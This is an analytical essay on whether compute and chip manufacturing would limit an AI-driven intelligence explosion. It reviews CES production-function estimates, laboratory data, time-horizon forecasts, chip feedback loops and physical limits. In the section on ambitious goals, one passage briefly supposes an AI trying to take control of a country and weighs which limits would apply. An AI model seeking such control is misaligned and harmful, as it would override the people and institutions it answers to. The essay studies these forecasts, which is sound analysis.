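Economists often describe a factory's output with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Applied to AI research, it is

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is the amount of research work that people and AIs do, and $Y$ is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ is the elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $K$ at today's values, and Davidson sets it at one half. $\rho$ describes how well the two inputs can replace each other. If it is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much adding more of the other can raise $Y$.

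Now keep $K$ at 1 and let $L$ grow without limit. With a negative $\rho$, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero, which leaves a top speed of

$$Y_{\max} = \alpha^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho} \quad \text{for } \alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table gives this top speed as a multiple of today's pace. The last three columns show how fast progress would be after the amount of research work had grown by the factor at the top of each column.

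| $\rho$ | Top speed | 10× the work | 1,000× the work | 100,000× the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 |
| 0 | none | 3.2 | 32 | 316 |

At $\rho$ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which half of the work takes as long as before. At $\rho$ = 0, it becomes $\sqrt{KL}$, which has no ceiling, but doubling the pace takes four times as much research work.

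Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out. They knew of no good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research, so they used a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This elasticity, $\sigma$, is the percentage by which companies increase their machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of machines. It equals $1/(1-\rho)$, so 0.7 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4 and a top speed of about 6 (or −0.43 and 5 without rounding). Other estimates from the wider economy put $\rho$ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives top speeds between about 2 and 100.

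The weight $\alpha$ matters more than Davidson allows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. By their rule, the weight of computing would then be near two thirds, and the top speed at $\rho$ = −0.4 would be only 2.8, compared with 16 if the weight were one third.

### Why AI research may be less limited than a factory

Economists estimated $\rho$ in settings where the amount of labour per machine varied by about a factor of two. In the Forethought note, Davidson objects to applying such results to increases of a thousandfold or more. Under the formula, different values of $\rho$ give similar results when the change in labour is small. If research work doubles and the chips stay the same, the pace rises by 41 percent at $\rho$ = 0, by 38 percent at −0.4 and by 33 percent at −1. A study would have to measure this gain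 to within a percentage point or two to distinguish no ceiling ($\rho$ = 0) from a ceiling of about 6 ($\rho$ = −0.4).

Estimates of $\rho$ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested that extra workers at first have to share the existing machines, and that companies later invent ways of working that suit the new ratio of workers to machines. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise their research like this in days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace computer experiments entirely by reasoning through the arithmetic themselves. Davidson doesn't expect this to work in practice, because AIs' reasoning also runs on chips and would take far more computing than running the experiment.

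A better reply is that researchers need computing only to run experiments. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. It may also let them run twice as many AI researchers. If it does, both inputs in the formula double, and so does the pace, whatever $\rho$ is. The ceiling would then rise with every improvement in software.

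A sceptic can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs count. If such an experiment takes 1 percent of a laboratory's chips, better software makes the model in it more capable but doesn't let the laboratory run more experiments. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to predict from ever smaller tests how a method will work at full size. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The world can therefore run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed.

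This history is good evidence against a hard limit. But the number of AI researchers grew quickly in the same years, which may have made up for part of the loss. There is also reason to doubt small tests, because researchers using them could easily miss gains that depend on scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues found.

Factory data measure the effect of adding workers, but an AI could also be a smarter worker than a person. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. A better researcher learns more from each test, which has much the same effect in the formula as extra chips. Davidson expects faster thinking to help too, but his case for this is weaker, because an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person still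 has to wait a day for a test that takes a day.

Davidson gives most weight to the number of different routes to better AI. The formula describes a process that stalls when any one input runs short, but an AI company needs only one route that works. It could stop failing experiments early, build better tools around existing models, or have its models generate their own training data. It could also speed up the programs that run on its chips. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 percent on an internal test of writing kernels, the low-level programs that do a chip's arithmetic, compared with 29 percent for GPT-5.5. Testing whether a kernel is faster doesn't require training a large model. But these gains can run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel that is already 50 percent efficient can improve by at most a factor of two.

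With so many options, Davidson finds a top speed below 10 implausible, even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, and has doubts about anything below 30. He concludes that $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, a judgment he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could simply accept a low top speed.

He also thinks the exact value within this range makes little difference until research work has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests the value matters earlier, since a thousand times as much work makes progress 10 times as fast at $\rho$ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at $\rho$ = 0.

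Davidson concludes that there is a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the limits on computing. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. That much growth would normally take about five years if software improves 10-fold per year, or ten and a half years if it improves 3-fold, so software would have to improve on average at least 5 to 10 times as fast as it does now. If it could improve at most 6 times as fast, the explosion would be impossible at the 3-fold rate and barely possible at the 10-fold rate, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

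Forethought published the note as rough research to get feedback, and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. Davidson calls his percentages very tentative and isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree on the final answer.

### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the factory data with data from AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each one they estimated the research computing $K$, the number of employees $H$, the average wage $w$ and the price of computing $p$. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible should then follow

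$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by more than doubling computing per employee, $\sigma$ is above 1, and the two inputs can replace each other well enough that adding researchers on the same chips could raise research output without limit. If computing per employee less than doubles, $\sigma$ is below 1, and output would eventually hit a ceiling unless the researchers got more chips.

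Whitfill and Wu found a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much computing per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing. They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing. The number of these experiments is the research computing divided by the computing used for training, times a constant for how far researchers can scale their tests down. This gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

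Both results come from the same fall in the share of spending that went to wages. The price of computing dropped steeply over the decade, so the companies were shifting money toward an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when they can easily substitute one input for the other. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive even though computing got cheaper. If the input is counted in experiments instead, the companies were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising, which makes sense only if they couldn't do without it.

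Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two measures. They have better data for raw computing, but adding the size of training runs to the equation reverses the result, which shouldn't happen if raw computing is the right measure.

The weakest figure is the one for research computing. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that computing for research other than final training runs was about nine times that for the final runs that year, which is 27 times Whitfill and Wu's ratio. An error of the same proportion for every company and year would not affect $\sigma$. But a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. The estimate of −0.10 therefore describes how companies responded to the rising price of experiments without using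 any information on how many they ran. The equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation, but this does not make the estimate more reliable, because the size of training runs appears on both sides.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave similar results, including one without the 2024 data and one with DeepMind alone. The result for raw computing is less stable than they suggest, though. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating the price of computing. With equal weights, 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no ceiling.

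Whitfill and Wu also worked out what $\sigma$ means for the software feedback loop. Let $r$ again be the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If $\sigma$ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware as long as $r$ is greater than 1. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, part of the work still depends on chips, so $r$ has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

With equal weights this is 2, well above the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. If $\sigma$ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. But if discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

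These conditions assume that better software doesn't reduce the computing that experiments need. If it reduces that computing at the same rate as it increases the number of AI researchers, an $r$ above 1 is enough for any $\sigma$. The dispute is then again about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on $\sigma$ inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare the results, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, but their answers would have to be improbably precise to be useful. Asking about a hundred times the researchers would distinguish values of $\rho$ much better, since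 the pace would be 10 times today's at $\rho$ = 0 and about 4 times at $\rho$ = −0.4. However, no manager has experience of a team that large.

### If computing grows more slowly

The other way to study the problem is to assume that experiments are the bottleneck and work out the consequences. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months.

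In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute $AC$, with $A$ for algorithmic efficiency and $C$ for training compute. Efficiency improves only through experimental compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ how much additional experiments help. Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

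$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where $g$ stands for a growth rate. Software progress then depends entirely on growth in experimental compute. If training compute grows at the same rate $g$, and $e$ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute, the horizon grows at the rate

$$g_Y = e\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If computing stopped growing, software would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

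The formula requires $e$ to stay constant as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods but differ in size. A single value of $e$ explained 91 percent of the variation within these families, and 95 percent after they corrected for how well the amount of training data suited each model's size. Gains seemed to level off somewhat among the largest models.

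The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025. Under these projections, the company's computing grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then be able to complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if computing had kept growing at its earlier pace. The slowdown would delay reaching 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks by about seven years.

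The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a quarter of its former rate, a milestone that was one year away takes four years, and one that was two years away takes eight. A fall in $e$ would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling off among large models, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

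The model assumes that no amount of research work, human or AI, can make up for missing experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. It therefore can't be evidence that experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast holds only if labour isn't the bottleneck, or until an explosion begins.

They also tried a version that includes human researchers, with labour given a weight of 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold per year. Halving the growth of computing then slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. But AI agents could increase the amount of research work much faster than hiring does. If the amount of work grew tenfold per year, the same equation would give a slowdown of only a quarter to a third.

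OpenAI's spending on computing shows no sign of slowing yet. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This is consistent with the forecast of rapid growth until about 2028. But if the budget tripled again in both 2027 and 2028, it would reach $450 billion.

Even with unlimited money, OpenAI couldn't keep up this growth for long. If its computing keeps growing about 4-fold per year while the amount the world adds each year grows about 2.5-fold, OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing would rise from 10–15 percent at the end of 2025 to about half by the end of 2028. If OpenAI's computing then grew only as fast as the world's supply, a year's worth of progress would take about a year and a half under the model. That slowdown is much milder than the forecast's, provided that chip factories can keep up growth of 2.5-fold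 per year.

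## How much an AI could speed up the making of chips

No AI company can outgrow the world's supply of chips for long, but a capable AI might help increase that supply. It could do the work of the engineers who design chips and plan factories. If it then ran on the chips it had designed, it would think faster and could design the next ones sooner.

### The argument from shrinking doubling times

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put this idea into two equations. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when people do all the research, and that the pace of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers. Let $c$ be the size of the research community, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human one. Let $x$ be the computing power per dollar and $R$ the yearly spending on artificial researchers.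 Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac, \qquad A = \frac{\ln 2}{4}$$

In Solomonoff's model, spending adds artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending then adds more researchers. $R$ is the number of artificial researchers that a year's spending buys at the starting price, divided by the number of human researchers. For any positive $R$, the number of researchers and the amount of computing a dollar buys both become infinite on a definite date. In Solomonoff's main example, $R$ is 0.1. The research community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold and about one more year to grow tenfold again, then becomes infinite six weeks later. With ten times the spending, it becomes infinite after about four and a half years instead of 11.

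Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, so he estimated instead that the research community would be at least 100 times as large after those 11 years.

A better-known version counts the speed of the researchers instead of their number. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes it from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once AIs do the research at human speed, they need 24 months for the first doubling. After that they think twice as fast, so two years of research take them 12 months, and then six:

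$$24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + \dots = 48 \text{ months}$$

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speeds close to the physical limit. He also reports that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

By then Yudkowsky (2008) had returned to the scenario as a teaching example in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he called it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and listed its assumptions. Everyone involved has to run on the new chips, including the customers who buy them and the investors who pay for the factories. Robots have to provide hands and senses that speed up along with the minds, and chips have to be far from their physical limits.

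The example does show why running on a computer is different from using one. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, the next doubling would take perhaps 19 months instead of 18. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would buy more of them, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. If his guess is about right, faster computers have done little to speed up human chip designers, and we can learn little from the past about designers who are software.

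### A step that thinking cannot shorten

Suppose that 6 of the first 24 months go to something that happens at the same pace however fast the researchers think, such as making the chips. Only the other 18 months shrink. The doubling after $n$ earlier ones then takes

$$6 + \frac{18}{2^n}$$

months, which gives 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 for the first four. The doublings never take less than six months each, so there is no longer a date by which infinitely many have happened. This is Amdahl's law again, with the factory as the part that doesn't speed up.

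The table shows how much depends on the length of the fixed step. Ten doublings make computers about a thousand times as fast.

| Fixed part of the first 24 months | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Growth per year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 12, 6, 3 | 4 years | infinite after 48 months |
| 3 months | 24, 13.5, 8.3, 5.6 | 6 years | 16× |
| 6 months | 24, 15, 10.5, 8.3 | 8 years | 4× |
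| 12 months | 24, 18, 15, 13.5 | 12 years | 2× |
| 18 months | 24, 21, 19.5, 18.8 | 16 years | 1.6× |
| All 24 months | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 20 years | 1.4× |

Each extra month of fixed time adds eight months to the time needed for a thousandfold improvement. If the fixed step takes a year or more, growth settles at no more than 2-fold per year. That is faster than the current 49 percent annual growth in price-performance, but not by a huge margin.

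Fast thinkers could make more than one doubling per round, though. Researchers who think 64 times as fast as people could do the thinking for four doublings in about five weeks. If they put all four into one new chip, they would get a 16-fold improvement in seven months. They could also start on the next chip while the factory was still making the last one, as chip companies do today. Either method can beat one doubling every six months, so the long-run rates in the table aren't strict limits. Chip speed would still remain finite, because the chips that arrive on any day come from thinking done at least six months earlier at a finite speed.

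The benefit of these methods depends on how far a designer can get without seeing a real chip. A designer who attempts four doublings in one leap has to work with transistors that nobody has made yet, and a mistake in the first doubling could spoil the other three. Yudkowsky considers a similar obstacle, in which chips stop improving for ten years until someone makes a difficult breakthrough. Minds running 64 times as fast could do ten years of research in less than two months if the breakthrough is an idea, but they may still have to wait most of the ten years if people need that time to develop and build a new kind of factory.

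### From design to data centre

The fixed step takes much longer for some improvements than for others. The shortest route is to design a new chip for an existing factory. Designing a leading AI chip takes roughly two to three years, and nearly all of the work happens on computers. Engineers decide what the chip should do, describe its circuits in code, arrange billions of transistors and wires, and simulate the result.

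AI already helps design chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that the simpler circuit would go into one of Google's upcoming AI chips. In October 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had shrunk parts of its first chip. He added that human engineers would have found the same savings, but it might have taken them another month. Both companies were describing their own products, and although they reported better parts, neither reported finishing a whole chip in half the time. I still expect design to see the largest gains first, because a program can check much of the work without anyone making a chip.

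Next, a factory makes a few samples, which takes several months, and engineers test them. If they find a serious fault, they have to correct the design and wait for new samples. Better simulation can reduce the number of faults, but it can't make the samples arrive sooner. Full production then begins. A silicon wafer, the disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, spends about three months going through more than a thousand steps of coating, exposure to light, etching and cleaning.

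If a chip needs two years of design, six months of samples and corrections, and three months in the factory, an AI that did the design in a week would cut the total from 33 months to about nine. New generations could then appear almost four times as often, but going any faster would require speeding up the factory.

An AI that needs a million new chips would also have to wait for factories to make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that factories can start on a new design within weeks, but need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth since 2024, this would take about nine months. An AI could shorten the wait by giving the first new chips to the projects that need them most, or by raising the share of working chips on each wafer.

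Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer because they need new machines. The most important machines use ultraviolet light to project circuit patterns onto wafers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. Customers typically wait a year or more for one. A research result at ASML improves chips only after ASML has built it into a machine and a chipmaker has that machine working in a factory.

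A new factory takes longer still. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. If each doubling of computing required a new factory that took three years to build, computing would grow only 26 percent a year. Companies avoid this by building several factories at once. They can also switch capacity from phone and personal computer chips to AI chips, but only until there is little left to switch.

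### Memory, buildings and power

A finished processor also needs memory. AI chips use stacks of memory layers that deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. In 2023, the magazine Asterisk put the price of the most advanced kind at $120 per gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. The magazine doubted that manufacturers could go beyond 12 layers, because memory loses data when it gets hot. Engineers found ways around that limit, and SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, announced a 16-layer stack in 2024. The magazine also described a possible future in which slow memory held back training so much that GPT-5 did not arrive until 2040, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

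Memory makers then could not produce enough to meet demand. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold everything it would make in 2026. In December its American competitor Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers so it could supply its larger customers. An AI that doubled processor output in these conditions would mostly produce processors without memory. Making more memory would require more memory factories, which take about as long to build as other chip factories.

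Chips then need a building and electricity. xAI says that it set up the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in 122 days, but it used an existing factory and brought in its own gas turbines. Developers without those options may wait years for a connection to the grid, and large turbines have long waiting lists too. Making chips faster would not help a developer that can't power them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was no longer a lack of chips, and that some might sit in storage because he had nowhere to plug them in.

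Developers have cancelled data centres in several American states because local residents objected to the noise, the water use or the effect on electricity bills. Better engineering could answer some of these objections, but an AI's ability to think faster wouldn't make planning boards meet more often. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible future limits on computing. Of these, a successful AI could most easily supply capital, since it could earn the money.

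### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues sort this into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves AI programs. In the chip technology loop, AI makes each chip better by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by also doing the physical work, from mining the raw materials to running the factories. Their estimates for each loop, which they call very rough, are as follows.

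| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it keeps accelerating by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50 percent | $10^{12}$ |
| Chip technology | months to refit factories, many months to make the chips | 65 percent | $10^{6}$ |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80 percent | $10^{5}$, or $10^{14}$ with all the sun's energy |

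The production loop is the slowest, but it is also the most likely to accelerate. This fits Trammell's distinction between making goods and making discoveries, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots increases output further. Scarce raw materials could weaken the loop, although Davidson and colleagues argue that new methods have historically more than made up for scarcity.

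The chance of acceleration rises to 75 percent with the software and chip technology loops together, and to 90 percent with all three. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. They also assume that AI has already taken over all the relevant work, which for chip production requires robots that can build and run a factory. Davidson and colleagues expect chip production to be automated last. They also expect the automation of chip research to lag behind that of software, partly because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside a few companies, where AI developers can't easily collect it as training data.

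Each jump in AI as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has needed about a thousand times more effective compute. A millionfold improvement in chip technology would therefore be enough for only two such jumps, and improvements in software would be enough for four.

In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. Progress has to wait for better chips and new factories, then restarts gradually and eventually becomes very fast. Hardware holds the AI back for a period that depends on how long factories take to build. In another scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI can shorten the delays in the other two loops before the software loop runs out.

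We don't know how short the delays could become. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies can double in about a day under good conditions, and each new fly has a small brain. Computing hardware can therefore be built that fast, from sugar and yeast. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and no one knows whether a factory for general-purpose chips could come close to that speed. I think the plant in Arizona is better evidence about the next ten years than the flies are.

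### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip research has become much less productive over the past half century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the paper, says research productivity for semiconductors falls by 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, it halves about every ten years.

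In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses this finding to argue against the idea that AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are harder. He argues that even a modest decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

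AI could supply the extra researchers. If the next four decades of Moore's law need another 18-fold increase, hiring and training that many people would be hard, but the number of AI copies needed would be fairly small. Thorstad considers whether AI researchers might also avoid the decline in research productivity that people face. He grants that they would be better at mastering a large body of existing knowledge, which is part of what slows people down. But he says the decline would remain, because the ideas left to find are just as scarce for a machine. He is right about that, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

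Bloom and colleagues report an 18-fold rise in research effort, or 4.2 doublings, which Thorstad dates to the period from 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21.5 times in that time, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Davidson and colleagues also report about five doublings of price-performance for each doubling of research inputs, and they take this as a reason to expect acceleration.

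With a fixed number of researchers, progress would slow down, as Thorstad says. Cunningham and colleagues count semiconductors among the fields where sustained growth requires ever more research effort. But if the researchers are AIs running on the chips, the test for the software feedback loop applies, with $r$ as the number of doublings in density for each doubling of research. The historical figures give an $r$ of 21.5 / 4.2, or about 5.1, so each doubling in density would take about 57 percent as long as the last.

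Yudkowsky's series, which allowed for no such decline, becomes

$$24 + 13.7 + 7.9 + 4.5 + \dots \approx 56 \text{ months}$$

The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured delays the point at which chip improvement would become infinite from month 48 to month 56. If each round of improvement includes a fixed six-month manufacturing step, that point never arrives. The fixed step adds four years to the time needed for a thousandfold improvement, and the decline in productivity adds another six months. Manufacturing time is therefore a much stronger argument against explosive improvement in chips than declining research productivity.

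This calculation treats research as pure thinking, so it overstates how much an AI could speed up progress. The effort that grew 18-fold also included laboratories, test wafers and expensive machines. If thinking gets half the weight and the equipment stays the same, each doubling takes 81 percent as long as the last, and the limit moves to about ten and a half years. If thinking gets less than about a fifth of the weight, progress doesn't accelerate. Davidson and colleagues also expect the return to thinking alone to be below five, though probably above one.

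Thorstad's second argument fits the evidence on factories better. Better hardware needs mines, plants, machinery and a great deal of energy. These couldn't plausibly all become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow one is enough to delay the whole process. This is a strong objection to an explosion within days or weeks, but a weaker one to an explosion that takes ten years, since most of the slow steps take between a few months and four years.

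He also doubts that better chips make an AI proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains on the usual measures. However, some of those measures understate the gain. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten. An AI with twice the hardware can also run twice as many copies of itself, even if no copy is more intelligent.

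### Where better chips run out

Every formula so far assumes that chips can keep improving. The magazine Asterisk gave two separate reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. The first is that smaller transistors take less energy to switch on or off, and once that energy is close to the energy of random heat, they switch by accident. The magazine cites an estimate that this happens when the gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nanometres long. The second is that chipmakers print patterns with light, which can't produce details much smaller than its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they scatter off the material and blur the pattern.

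Chips can improve in other ways. Asterisk expected at least a tenfold gain in density by 2030 from stacking transistors in layers, and up to a tenfold gain in speed from chips designed for a single purpose. Switches that use light could be far faster than transistors, but fewer fit on a chip because the channels that carry the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide. Laboratories have also used new materials to make a transistor with a gate of 0.34 nanometres. Putting a hundred billion of them on every chip is much harder, and an AI would have to work out how to do it in a real factory.

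Energy sets a more general limit. Nearly all chips today use a technology called CMOS. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient it could become by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. If efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, chips will reach that limit around 2039. An AI that sped up chip research would mainly bring that date forward.

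Technologies beyond CMOS would still face Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for one 16-bit operation, some 240 million times as much. But a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, energy efficiency could improve about a millionfold, which is also what Davidson and colleagues estimate for chip technology as a whole. In the series with a six-month fixed step, a millionfold improvement would take 13 years. Cooling the chips wouldn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chips saved.

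Reversible computing avoids most erasures, and Davidson and colleagues mention that it could conceivably take chips beyond the millionfold improvement. But it needs more hardware, because reversible circuits save energy by working slowly. In typical designs, the energy lost per operation falls in proportion to the speed, so running each circuit at a tenth of the speed cuts the energy per operation to a tenth and the power per circuit to a hundredth. The same power station can then run a hundred times as many circuits, which together do ten times as much work. An AI short of electricity would gain a lot from this, but factories would have to make a hundred times as many circuits, and each copy of the AI would probably think more slowly.

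## Which ambitious goals need more computing and which wait on other things

A three-year wait for a new chip factory holds back an AI only if its goal needs the chips. Extra computing would affect goals such as proving a theorem, curing a disease and running a billion simulated minds differently. The table sorts goals by what a thousand times the computing would do for them.

| Kind of goal | Example | What 1,000 times the computing buys | What else limits it |
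|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | proving a conjecture | many more attempts, some of which may succeed | the quality of the AI's ideas |
| Exact search | finding the best of all combinations | about 10 more elements | how fast the problem grows |
| Experiments | developing a drug | at most the time now spent thinking | cells, patients and regulators |
| Construction | building an industry of robots | better plans and designs | factories and parts |
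| Competition | winning a market | a big lead, but only if rivals don't get the same | what the rivals have |
| Computation itself | running as many minds as possible | 1,000 times as many minds | very little |

Most real goals combine several kinds of work. An AI trying to take control of a country would have to plan, build things and beat opponents, and different limits would apply to each of these.

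### Problems that need only thought

A proof needs no laboratory, so mathematics is a good place to look for goals that computing alone can reach. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured what a fixed amount of computing achieves. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

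The AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It worked without human help or internet access and had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Four other leading models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra many further attempts, which brought the totals to five problems solved and over $220,000 spent. The first run had cost roughly $20,000, so spending 11 times as much seems to have produced two and a half times as many solutions. But the later attempts had larger budgets and varying software around the model, and some problems got more tries than others, so it is impossible to tell which change helped.

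The first run also undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so the test used an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Most failed attempts actually cost about $550, which puts the true cost of the run near $37,000. When Astra had spent $300, its budget display showed about $160, and it might have paced itself differently with a correct display. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom counted it only among the additional results.

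The results for individual problems are more useful than the totals. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47. It solved each of two others in only one of three attempts, for $363 and $617, so a bigger budget and a few more tries helped with those. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 other problems. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 1.7 percent. An attempt cost about $1,100 on average, so another solution would then cost over $60,000.

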